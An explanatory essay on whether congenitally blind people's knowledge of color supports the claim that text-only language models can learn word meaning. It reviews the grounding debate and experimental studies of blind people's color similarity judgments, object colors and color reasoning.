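# Blind people's knowledge of color as evidence that language models can learn from text alone

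## Why blind people's color knowledge matters to the debate about language models

Congenitally blind people (those blind from birth or the first months of life, with at most a faint perception of light) learn a good deal about color, though only through language and inference. Their knowledge matters to the debate about whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn what words mean from text alone. According to the argument from blindness, if a person can learn what "red" means without seeing anything red, then perhaps a system trained only on text can learn what words mean too.

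The underlying dispute is much older than computers. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that all our ideas come from experience. He wrote in *An Essay on Human Understanding* that a child who grew up seeing only black and white would have no idea of scarlet or green, just as nobody knows the taste of a pineapple before trying one. Locke also thought that explanation could not make up for missing eyesight. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports the example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and could go on calling them "yellow" while believing that the word describes their texture.

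Locke grants that the blind speaker gets the sentence right. In Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Marina Bedny, one of the three researchers, describes the intuition that a blind person can learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow and still lack any deeper understanding of color. A common complaint about language models is similar, that they produce the right words without understanding them. Experiments have contradicted much of Locke's view of blind people, but not all of it.

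### Learning from text

A text-only model is a language model trained on written language, without images, sound or other sensory data. It is trained to predict the next word in a text. According to the Berkeley psychologist Steven Piantadosi in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the word that actually comes next serves as an error signal for adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For example, if the text reads "the ripe tomato was red" and the model gave "red" a low probability, the adjustment raises it. By 2023, a typical model was trained on hundreds of billions of words and pieces of words. Developers often also tune the model on people's opinions of its answers, but this adds no sensory data.

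Training on text alone leaves out grounding, a connection between a word and the things it stands for, made through perception or action. A child, for example, may hear "tomato" while looking at one or eating it. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024), lists bodily sensations, emotions and hunger among the things that contribute to human language learning. Pavlick also describes a looser sense of grounding, in which a word connects to something in the head, such as one's idea of democracy. The debate over text-only models is mostly about the narrower sense.

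In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol-grounding problem. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain it with a dictionary in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up any word but will find only more Chinese. Harnad argued that some of the symbols have to connect to something outside the language.

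Someone can know one part of a word's meaning without knowing another. A word's reference, or extension, is the set of things in the world that it picks out, such as all red things for "red". Its relational meaning, or intension, is its relations to other words, such as red being a color and being closer to orange than to green. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red discs can sort red things from the rest but has none of the relational meaning. Locke's blind speaker supposedly lacks both, since anyone who knew that yellow is a color, and that colors are seen and not felt, would not mistake it for a texture. This makes the marigold example stronger than it needs to be, but also testable, because one can ask blind people what sort of thing yellow is.

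### The octopus test

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against text-only models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. In the version told in *You Are Not a Parrot*, New York magazine's profile of Bender, they exchange messages using telegraphs left by earlier visitors. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen either island, but it is very good at finding patterns in the signals, and eventually it starts impersonating one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but in the summary by van Duijn and colleagues, the deception breaks down when the other islander asks for help against a bear.

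*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) retells the octopus test with a coconut. The octopus is skilled at using the word "coconut", but that does not help it determine which object is a coconut. Knowing which other words appear near "coconut" does not help either, because the octopus does not know what those words refer to. The argument depends mostly on this last point. Someone who has never seen a zebra can understand the word through "horse" and "stripes" if they know what those words refer to, but none of the octopus's words are grounded in this way. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

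Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on text alone can understand language. In a 2022 survey of people working on natural language processing, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half thought it could in some non-trivial sense. Many systems now also take in images and sound, and an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets some feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument. Text-only models are still a clearer test of what can be learned from language, because when a model also takes in images, it is hard to tell what it learned from text.

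### Piantadosi and Hill's reply

Piantadosi and Felix Hill, of the AI company DeepMind, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. They first point out that words such as "justice" and "wit" have meaning but no object to refer to. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such thing exists, and "perpetual motion machine" makes sense although no such thing could exist. People can also reason that the king of San Francisco, if there were one, would live in the Presidio. Two terms can also have the same referent but different meanings. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, yet people once took them for different bodies.

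A defender of grounding can answer some of these examples. Aphids and accordions exist, and someone who has encountered both can combine the two ideas. The idea of justice is harder to build this way. But the examples mainly show that a word can be meaningful without a referent of its own, which doesn't establish that a whole vocabulary could do without referents.

The example of the postage stamp is meant to close part of that gap, since "stamp" is a very concrete word. People can picture a stamp, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large packages, or could sell and track them entirely online. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People who know the word haven't thought through all these cases in advance, so what they know cannot be a list of referents or a picture. The cases share a function, since in each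 one somebody pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The concept of a stamp also changes when related concepts change. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

This is the idea of conceptual role, the part a concept plays in thought through its relations to other concepts. Some philosophers, Ned Block among them, take that role to be the concept's meaning. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an illustration from Block:

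$$f = m \cdot a$$

The equation F = ma states how force, mass and acceleration constrain one another without quite defining any of them, and people can think meaningfully with it even if they can't say what mass ultimately is. On this view, knowing the right relations lets a person work out what a concept refers to, rather than the other way around. This is how someone can recognize that a glass square counts as a stamp. Neither a language model's training data nor its architecture can therefore settle whether it has meanings. That requires examining how its internal states relate to one another. If a model assigns high probability to people affixing stamps to letters so that the letters can be delivered, it has already acquired some of the concept of a stamp.

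Piantadosi and Hill argue that predicting words can produce such relations because human concepts generated the text. Similarly, physicists could work back from the moon's movements to a theory of gravity because gravity had produced the movements. A more technical comparison is with a 1980 paper by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many changing variables from a record of a single measurement over time, roughly by plotting each reading against earlier ones. Text, in the same way, is a low-dimensional projection of how people use their concepts, and a good enough learner might recover some of what was projected. Results of this kind assume that the measurement picks up a trace of everything one hopes to recover, and Piantadosi and Hill do not argue that text meets that condition. They offer the comparison as a reason to distrust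 quick intuitions about what a learner can get out of text.

They also concede that models capture human concepts imperfectly and that reference plays a part in meaning, though they treat it as an optional aspect of conceptual role that is relevant to some concepts and not to others. Models trained on images as well as text match human judgments better than models trained on text alone, and they allow that the most human-like understanding may need a perceptual environment and a capacity to act similar to ours. They agree that the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but they compare this to people having a concept of water before anyone knew its chemical composition. Learning that water was H₂O enriched a meaning that was already there. In their view, perception would likewise add to the meaning a text-only model already has.

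Color is a hard case for this account because what red looks like seems to be nearly all there is to red. The stamp example works so well because a stamp's appearance is incidental to its being a stamp. If relations to other concepts supply much of the meaning even of color words, they probably do so for most words. The evidence on color that Piantadosi and Hill cite comes from models. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models' representations of color terms partly match the color space that people perceive. A skeptic can accept that result and reply that representing how color words relate to each other is not the same as understanding them. Evidence from blind people is harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone doubts that they understand language.

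### The argument and its two versions

Nobody seems to have given the argument a canonical form. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Congenitally blind people have never seen color. What they know about it comes through language and inference.
2. They nevertheless know much of what color words mean.
3. So perceiving what a word stands for is not necessary for knowing much of its meaning.
4. A text-only model also gets its information about color through language.
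5. Whatever blind people get from language, a model can get from text.
6. So text alone is sufficient for understanding color words, and presumably other words too.

The modest version stops at line 3. It needs only the facts about blind people and a view of what counts as "much" of a word's meaning, and makes no claim about machines. In the debate, it can be used against the objection that a model cannot know anything of what "red" means because it has never seen red. Anyone who makes that objection has to explain why the same reasoning fails for a blind person.

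The strong version goes on to line 6, which is a large step. If a learner can do without one source of information, it doesn't follow that a single other source is enough. Blind people cannot see a tomato, but they can hold it and taste it, and they learn to talk among people who are doing things with tomatoes. In the terms of the octopus test, their color words are ungrounded but connected to many grounded words. So the modest version, if it is true, refutes the claim that every word needs its own perceptual contact. It does not refute the claim that some words do, which is all that Harnad's dictionary requires. The strong version therefore depends on line 5, which the studies of blind people do not test.

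### Who makes the argument

The argument fits Piantadosi and Hill's theory well, but others made the link to blindness. Piantadosi and Hill's 2022 paper cites color studies of text-only models but does not mention blind people. Neither does Piantadosi's long 2023 postscript answering critics of his paper on Chomsky. He also gave a talk that year on meaning in language models. Carpenter (2023), in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*, says the talk focused on Susan Gelman's work on how concepts develop.

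Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, compared language models with blind people's knowledge of color in a December 2021 essay, *Do large language models understand us?* In a section headed "modality chauvinism", Agüera y Arcas argued that no particular sense is essential to making a concept real, and quoted a 1929 article in which Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, described a private color scheme. Pink made Keller think of a baby's cheek, and one of her two reds was the red of warm blood. Agüera y Arcas wrote that the passage should give pause to anyone sure that LaMDA, Google's chatbot at the time, could not understand "redness". The shorter journal version, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022), omits that sentence but keeps the milder point that LaMDA's associations, like Keller's sense of color, rest on language and through it on other people's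 experience.

Helen Keller's knowledge of color is imperfect evidence that language models can learn from text alone. She lost her sight at nineteen months, so she had seen colors, though she may not have remembered them. Her associations with color also drew on more than words. She writes that the warm sun brings out smells that make her think of red, whereas LaMDA, the language model she has been compared to, had no sense of smell. Bender (2024, 2026) objects to the comparison for a different reason, arguing that it dehumanizes blind and Deafblind people.

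Others rely on experiments with blind people instead of on Keller. Abdou and colleagues discuss their results on color terms alongside the finding that people blind from birth have a striking understanding of color similarity, but they claim only a modest step toward knowing what kinds of meaning a model can acquire. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) comes closer to the strong version. It uses the evidence from blind people to support the idea that descriptions in language could contribute much to visual understanding, then draws on studies of models to suggest that text is enough to give models an understanding of basic sensory inputs.

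Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* gives the clearest statement of the modest version of the argument. It uses blind people's knowledge of color to question whether understanding language about visible things strictly requires seeing them. If it doesn't, there is one less reason to rule out language models' understanding of such language. Trott adds that the argument isn't meant to show that blind people and language models are comparable.

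## What people born blind know about color

The modest version of the argument is that blind people know much of what color words mean. This is true of some parts of the meaning but not others. Blind adults reason about why objects share a color much as sighted adults do, and many know which colors are similar. They are far less reliable about the color of a particular animal or fruit.

### What color is

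Locke's blind speaker took yellow for a texture. Some of the best evidence on whether real blind people make this kind of mistake comes from children. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years old, and their 1985 book, *Language and Experience*, made one of them, Kelli, well known among researchers. *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) reports tests of "look", "see" and "show" with a blind three-year-old girl, who is not named but is presumably Kelli.

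Blind children start saying "look" and "see" at about 30 months, as early as sighted children. To find out what one blind girl meant by these words, Landau and Gleitman gave her and four blindfolded sighted children simple instructions. When told to touch a table, they all tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes toward it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When told "touch the table but don't look at it", she banged it, and when she was then told she could look, she explored all its surfaces. Landau and Gleitman concluded that all the children understood "look" to mean exploring with their main sense, which for the blind girl was touch.

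She also understood that other people look at things in a different way than she did. To let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. When asked to let her mother see the back of her pants, she turned around if necessary. To stop her mother from seeing an object, she put her body in between. So by 36 months she knew that sight works at a distance, needs a line of sight, and can be blocked by a barrier.

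Landau and Gleitman also went through 15 hours of video of the girl with her mother to see how she could have learned this. As they first guessed, her mother said "look" when there was something within the girl's reach, but she used nearly all her common verbs that way, so the girl could not have told "look" apart from "play" or "put" by this alone. She could have used sentence structure, because her mother would say "let's see if Granny's home" but never "let's put if Granny's home". On Landau and Gleitman's account, a child needs evidence from both the form of the sentences and what is going on when people say them.

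The results on color words are in the book, not the 1984 paper. Later researchers have summarized them, including Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, with Landau as a co-author, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). At four, Kelli knew that color is a property of physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Kim and colleagues add that blind children do not apply color to mental things, and that Kelli knew her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. Kelli was only one child, but she shows that the marigold mistake is avoidable, because she had placed color in the right category by the age of four.

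Adults make finer distinctions about seeing. Bedny and four co-authors (2019) compared 25 blind and 22 sighted adults on verbs of sight and light. Both groups treated staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief, and both distinguished a flash from a glow by intensity and rhythm.

### How colors relate to one another

Most people would agree that orange is more like red than like blue. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman observed in 1970, in a passage that Bedny quotes, that people report this easily without being able to say anything significant about what experiencing orange is like. Similarity judgments are therefore a fair test for blind people, because they measure how the meanings of color words relate to each other without measuring the experience of color.

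Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, gave such a test to 48 college students in and around New York. Sixteen had been totally blind since the first six months of life, sixteen had lost their sight later, at around fifteen on average, and sixteen were sighted. The three groups had almost the same average verbal IQ. Marmor took nine color names (red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet) and put each of the 36 possible pairs on a card, in print or braille. The students ranked the pairs from most to least similar. Marmor told them to count two colors as similar if they blend into each other, and gave the example of white blending through gray into black.

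She then turned the rankings into maps with multidimensional scaling. The idea is easiest to see with cities. From a table of the distances between every two cities in a country, one can redraw the map of the country, apart from which way is north. Multidimensional scaling does the same with judged similarity. Each color gets a position on a plane, and the distance between colors *i* and *j* is the ordinary one:

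$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2}$$

The program moves the colors until the distances between them match the judgments as closely as possible, so pairs the students ranked as similar end up close together. It has no information about the spectrum, so if the colors come out in the order of the spectrum, that order must have been in the judgments.

All three groups' maps were color circles, with red next to orange and so on around to violet. The early-blind group's map differed only in swapping two pairs of neighbors, gold with yellow and purple with violet. People usually cite this result, but a map can have the right shape and still fit the judgments poorly. Marmor measured the fit by squaring the correlation between the distances in the rankings and those on the map, which gives the share of the variance that the map explains.

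| Group | Variance explained, one dimension | Two dimensions | Four dimensions | Students whom the two-dimensional map fitted well (over 50% of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 55% | 79% | 83% | 16 of 16 |
| Late blind | 48% | 72% | 79% | 15 of 16 |
| Early blind | 27% | 44% | 58% | 7 of 16 |

A map with four dimensions instead of two still fit the early blind less well than the others. This suggests that they disagreed with each other or ranked the cards less consistently, rather than all using a more complicated arrangement of colors that a flat map couldn't capture. Among the early-blind students whose rankings Marmor examined individually, the map explained between 8% and 83% of the variance, compared with 66% for the worst-fitting sighted student.

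Marmor described the early-blind students' knowledge as almost as precise as that of the sighted, which seems generous. She also argued that the circle was not just a product of pooling the students' partial knowledge. That is convincing for the seven students who fitted well, but the group's circle is weak evidence of what each of the other nine knew. Not all of this variation is related to blindness. Students with higher verbal IQs fitted their group's map better among both the sighted (a correlation of 0.76) and the early blind (0.65).

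Five of the blind students said they had used the spectrum or a color wheel, and ten said they hadn't. The ten also produced a circle, and it was about as good, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on having memorized the order of the rainbow. When asked how they had learned about colors, a few mentioned science classes, but the students mostly recalled chance conversations about colorful things such as rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress to please sighted people.

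Marmor's result surprised her because an earlier study had found something different. In 1975 Shepard and Lynn Cooper had presented an experiment with the same nine color names, in which fourteen sighted adults produced a color circle and six adults blind from birth did not. The blind adults' colors fell into a warm cluster (red, orange, yellow and gold) and a cool cluster containing the rest, though individuals varied a lot. Marmor offered two explanations. Six people may have been too few to show the range of what blind people know, and Shepard and Cooper hadn't reported their ages, which would matter if blind people go on learning about colors for many years. Another possible explanation, based on Marmor's own data, is that her students had picked up more than most people would, since they were in college and well above average in verbal IQ.

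The two studies also partly agree. In both, the blind participants separated warm colors from cool ones and varied far more than the sighted participants. The studies differ on how much finer structure the blind participants' knowledge of color had. When Shepard and Cooper published their work in 1992 as *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, their conclusion about totally blind people was not much more favorable than before. Every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal color vision, though some overlapped with the color-blind participants.

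When the color-blind participants ranked the names of colors, their rankings produced the normal color circle. When they ranked the colors themselves, the circle collapsed along the red–green dimension. So they knew relations between colors that they could not see, presumably from language. One participant was a rod monochromat, who has almost no working cones in the eye and sees in something like shades of gray. This person's rankings of the names were roughly close to normal. This is a single case, and someone who sees light and dark has more visual information than someone who sees nothing, but it is hard to explain how anyone could reconstruct the relations between hues from shades of gray without a good deal of help from language.

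Color words are also related to things other than colors, such as weight. People tend to judge red heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people do so too, but less strongly than the sighted. This fits Marmor's data, where the structure is also right but weaker.

### Which colors things have

A person can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what color a fox is. The main evidence on what blind people know about the colors of particular things is a 2019 study of animals by Kim and colleagues. They recruited twenty congenitally blind adults at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind in Florida and matched them with twenty sighted adults of similar age and education. Each participant got thirty cards with animal names in braille or print and sorted them into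 as many piles as they liked. Participants sorted the same cards several times, by shape, skin texture, color or pattern, and then habitat and diet.

To compare the groups, the researchers made a table for each participant with a 1 for every pair of animals in the same pile and a 0 for every other pair. Averaging each group's tables gave the proportion of its members who had put, say, the swan with the polar bear. The blind group's averages correlated with the sighted group's at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for color. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance the groups had in common, about 66% for shape, 59% for texture and 12% for color.

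The sighted participants sorted the animals by color very consistently. They put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, pigs and flamingos as pink, and pandas, skunks, zebras and killer whales as black and white. The blind participants' piles showed no such groups. The blind participants didn't share a color scheme of their own either, since the average blind person's piles matched the rest of the blind group (0.18) hardly better than they matched the sighted group (0.12). A sighted person's piles matched other sighted people's at 0.53. Color was also the only one of the three properties on which every blind participant could be distinguished from the sighted.

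This is odd, because color was the easiest of the three to put into words. The participants had named their piles, and the researchers measured how far the sighted ones used the same words, with a formula called Simpson's Diversity Index:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here *N* is the number of words that participants used for the piles containing a given animal, and *n*ᵢ is the number of times they used word *i*. *D* is the chance that two words drawn at random from the list are the same. It averaged 0.47 for color, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. A sighted person can describe an animal's color in one word, such as "white", whereas descriptions of shape were long and vague. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering such descriptions, they should have known color best. They knew it least, and researchers disagree about why.

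The study therefore cannot support the claim that blind people have a rich knowledge of color, although people often cite it for that. It found the least agreement between blind and sighted people on color, and the statements about color knowledge in its introduction rest on earlier work such as Marmor's. It is good evidence that blind and sighted people share a lot of knowledge about the shape and texture of animals.

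It is less clear how far the result extends beyond animals. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar than the sighted did, and Kim and colleagues point out that people in industrialized societies don't know much about animals to begin with. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Some of the difficulty is specific to color, because the blind participants largely agreed with the sighted when they sorted the same thirty animals by shape.

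Blind people seem to do better with food. In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill studied how blind and sighted people judge the similarity of everyday things. Most of the blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), though a few could not. In the main task, participants picked the odd one out of three items, such as a banana, a pineapple and a lime (the example is from The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*). The two groups' judgments were very similar overall, with correlations above 0.88. But for fruits and vegetables, the blind participants took color into account less than the sighted did, even when they knew the colors. For household items, the groups did not differ.

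A likely reason is that sighted people use color to tell a lime from a lemon and a ripe fruit from an unripe one. Blind people can do this by smell and touch, so they may know that limes are green but seldom need the fact. In terms of conceptual role, both groups connect "green" to "lime", but fewer of a blind person's other judgments about limes depend on that connection.

Even blind people's knowledge of food colors is patchy. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Bedny and two colleagues, 2021), 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted participants named the colors of 54 natural and manufactured things. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while practically all of the sighted participants did. This result is hard to reconcile with the high accuracy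 in Connolly's study, but the groups were small, so it may partly reflect who took part. Blind people do learn some color facts from others. According to Hauptman and colleagues, most agree that school buses are yellow, which nobody could work out without being told.

### Why things have their colors

The 2021 study mainly tested a different kind of knowledge, whether people know which kinds of things have a consistent color. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that two things of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same color. The things were natural, such as strawberries, manufactured with a color that serves a purpose, such as stop signs, or manufactured with a color that doesn't, such as books or cars. Blind and sighted participants both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and thought it less likely that two books would.

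To check whether participants just thought of natural things as more uniform in every respect, Kim's team also asked how likely two people would be to do the same thing with an object. The answers reversed, with both groups expecting more agreement about what to do with a car than about what to do with a leaf. So their expectation about strawberries was specifically about color. The blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast between natural things and things like books, but the pattern was the same in both groups. Someone who isn't sure what color a strawberry is can still be confident that the next one will be the same color.

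These answers could come from memory, since blind people may have heard that all stop signs are red and that cars come in many colors. To rule this out, the researchers invented objects from an unknown civilization on an island. They included green gems called "Enly", which the islanders used for power, and a yellow device called a "Kanpa", which sprayed odorless chemicals in the home. Participants heard about one such object and its color, then judged how likely the next one was to have the same color. Because the objects were invented, both groups had to reason from the kind of object it was. Their judgments were nearly the same as for real objects, and the small difference between the groups over natural things disappeared.

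The result for invented objects is the strongest evidence that blind people understand color. Sighted participants had no advantage, because no one has seen objects that do not exist. Participants also needed to know more than which words go together. Someone who had learned only that "banana" goes with "yellow" would have had no basis for answering questions about a Kanpa, one of the invented objects.

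In the last experiment, participants explained in their own words why things have the colors they do. For natural things, Barratt reports, about a third of each group said that's just how they are, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and about a quarter cited visibility. The groups differed more on manufactured things whose color has no function. Both often attributed the color to somebody's taste, but one group did so in 64% of its answers and the other in 44%.

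Explanations could make sense even when the color was wrong. In an example from Neuroscience News, someone who thinks polar bears are white can explain that the color lets them blend in with the snow, and someone who thinks they are black can explain that it lets them absorb heat. The second answer is wrong about the fur, but it still relates color to light, warmth and an animal's survival. In the National Eye Institute's 2021 summary of the study, Bedny concludes that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of color better than it conveys arbitrary facts, which is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected.

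## How color knowledge can be learned from language

The way blind people learn from language may explain why they know some things about color better than others. They may be told a fact directly, learn which words appear in similar contexts, or infer a thing's color from what else they know about it. Text-only models can clearly learn in the first two ways, but researchers disagree about the third.

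### Stated facts

The simplest way to learn that school buses are yellow is to hear someone say so. The learner can sometimes extend such a fact to similar things. For example, someone who knows that Skittles come in many bright colors may guess the same about M&Ms. But Hauptman and colleagues point out that these facts don't help with objects unlike any the learner has heard about. Remembering thousands of them is also harder for a person than for a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls.

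People also state relations between colors. To explain how her early-blind students could know the color circle, Marmor quoted Webster's Third New International Dictionary, which defines yellow as "somewhat less red than orange". She thought a reader could turn such definitions into similarity judgments by simple logic. Two colors are very similar if each appears in the other's definition, and less similar if they appear together only in the definition of a third color, as red and blue do in the definition of purple. But the dictionary places both purple and violet midway between red and blue, so a reader couldn't tell from this which is closer to blue, and the early-blind group's map swapped the two.

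In Marmor's other example, a listener could work out which colors are neighbors by noticing which color words combine, without definitions or deliberate teaching. English speakers say "bluish green" but not "bluish yellow", because green lies between blue and yellow in the spectrum.

It is less clear that blind people learn the colors of particular things mainly from descriptions. In their 2019 animal study in PNAS, Kim, Elli and Bedny argued that they don't, because color was the property that sighted people found easiest to describe and the one that blind people knew least about. This argument assumes that people often mention what they could easily describe. In a letter to the journal, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis tested this assumption on 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23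 of the 30 animals, the most common color word was not the animal's typical color. "White elephant", for instance, was more common than "gray elephant". Only 25% of color descriptions gave the typical color.

This is probably because speakers leave out what their listeners already know, so hardly anyone mentions that a ball is round. Researchers call this reporting bias. Similarly, "yellow banana" is a less likely word pair than "green banana", according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026). Ostarek and his co-authors concluded that blind people might well learn from descriptions and still know little about animal colors, because the descriptions are so inconsistent.

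Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* that listeners interpret what they hear. The Pink Panther, the Red Lion Hotel and black sheep appear in the subtitles, but people don't take these as facts about panthers, lions and sheep in general. If anything, "this crow is white" suggests that crows usually aren't. Blind participants' names for their piles of animals support this reply. These names varied more than sighted people's, but were still more likely to give an animal's typical color than another one.

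Ostarek's count undermines the original argument, because a property can be easy to describe and still seldom come up in conversation. But it gives equal weight to a passing "white elephant" and the statement "elephants are gray", and one clear statement may teach a listener more than many passing mentions. The subtitles are also mostly written for sighted audiences, and blind people might hear more descriptions than the subtitles contain. However, *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites recent work by Campbell and colleagues suggesting that the language blind children hear is not systematically different from what sighted children hear.

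### Co-occurrence

A learner can also find out that two words are related when they appear near the same other words, even if they never appear together. This is called second-order co-occurrence. In an example from *Words and Worlds Both*, "apple" and "peach" can become related because both occur with "sweet", "juicy" and "round". *Distributional Learning of Appearance* (Griffin, Wahab and Newell, 2013) applies this idea to appearance, proposing that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts.

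A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for color. Suppose someone counts how often three color words appear near "warm", "sunset" and "ice":

| | "warm" | "sunset" | "ice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| orange | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. With counts like these, it runs from 0, when two words share no neighbors, to 1, when they have the same neighbors in the same proportions:

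$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For red and orange:

$$\frac{8 \cdot 7 + 6 \cdot 7 + 0 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{98}} \approx 0.99$$

For red and blue:

$$\frac{8 \cdot 1 + 6 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 9}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{83}} \approx 0.15$$

So red ends up close to orange and far from blue, even if no two of the color words ever appeared together. Real systems use much larger vocabularies. A common kind, the word embedding, represents each word by a few hundred numbers, which a program adjusts until it can use them to predict the surrounding words well.

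In another 2019 letter to PNAS, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan tested word embeddings on the animals from Kim's study. Similarities between the embeddings correlated with people's judgments of shape, texture and color, even though the program had no mechanism for making inferences. The embeddings contained much less information about color than about shape, but the color information still helped predict blind people's answers. The embeddings also reflected which animals are biologically related, so a blind person could have learned even those relationships from how words co-occur.

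In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance but doubted that people acquire this knowledge by tracking word statistics. On every property, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings. The embeddings also led to mistakes that people never make, such as predicting that goldfish have feathers. They predicted blind people's color judgments better than sighted people's. Kim and her colleagues suggested that this may be because only the blind participants' color judgments followed biological relatedness, which the embeddings capture fairly well.

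Co-occurrence may be a better source of associations, such as red being hot and blue being cold, than of facts about particular animals. van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, used ratings from 12 congenitally blind and 20 sighted people, who had placed nine colors on 17 scales such as cold–hot and unripe–ripe. To find where blue belongs on the cold–hot scale, the researchers subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" and measured how closely the vector for "blue" pointed in the resulting direction:

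$$\cos(\text{hot} - \text{cold},\ \text{blue})$$

Embeddings trained on fiction gave the best predictions. When they placed a color one standard deviation further along a scale, sighted people's ratings shifted by 0.68 standard deviations and blind people's by 0.46. To find which sentences were responsible, the researchers first deleted every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives, but this made no meaningful difference. They then asked 100 students for words that fit both a color and an adjective, as "banana" might fit yellow and ripe. Deleting the sentences that contained any of the 242 words given by at least two students made the predictions much worse. The associations therefore seem to come mostly from words that link the color to the adjective.

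Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, confirmed that the embeddings learn these associations from second-order co-occurrence. Embeddings trained on fiction again made the best predictions, better than GPT-4's. When prompted, people could also identify some of the words most informative about an association.

This shows that the information is in the text, but not that blind people get it by tracking which words occur together. In the 2021 study, the embeddings predicted blind participants' ratings worse than sighted participants', though one might expect the opposite if blind people depend more on language. That may be because the blind participants agreed less with each other (0.35, against 0.49 for the sighted, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes any common source harder to detect. In a separate group of 100 students, those who read more fiction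 didn't give ratings closer to the fiction-trained embeddings, but the students may all have read and heard so much already that more fiction made little difference.

### Inference from kind and cause

In an example from Kim and colleagues, someone who learns that a "florb" is a kind of bird can use general knowledge of birds to infer that florbs have feathers and wings, without hearing anything about how they look. This kind of inference works much less well for color, because crows and swans are both birds but differ in color. That would explain why blind people in the animal study agreed with sighted people much more on shape and texture than on color.

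Ostarek and colleagues objected that this explanation is partly circular, since blind people have to learn what kinds of things there are, probably from language. They also thought inference was too general to supply specific facts. Kim's team accepts that blind people may learn about kinds through language, but the two sides still disagree about how much of a blind person's knowledge comes from remembering what people said and how much from reasoning about it.

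Knowing a manufactured object's purpose often helps more in predicting its color than knowing what kind of object it is. Hauptman's team asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors each of 60 artifacts was likely to have. The artifacts came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Having many colors served a purpose for only one item in each pair. A blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average estimates of a reference group of 40 sighted participants, compared with 0.72 for the other sighted participants.

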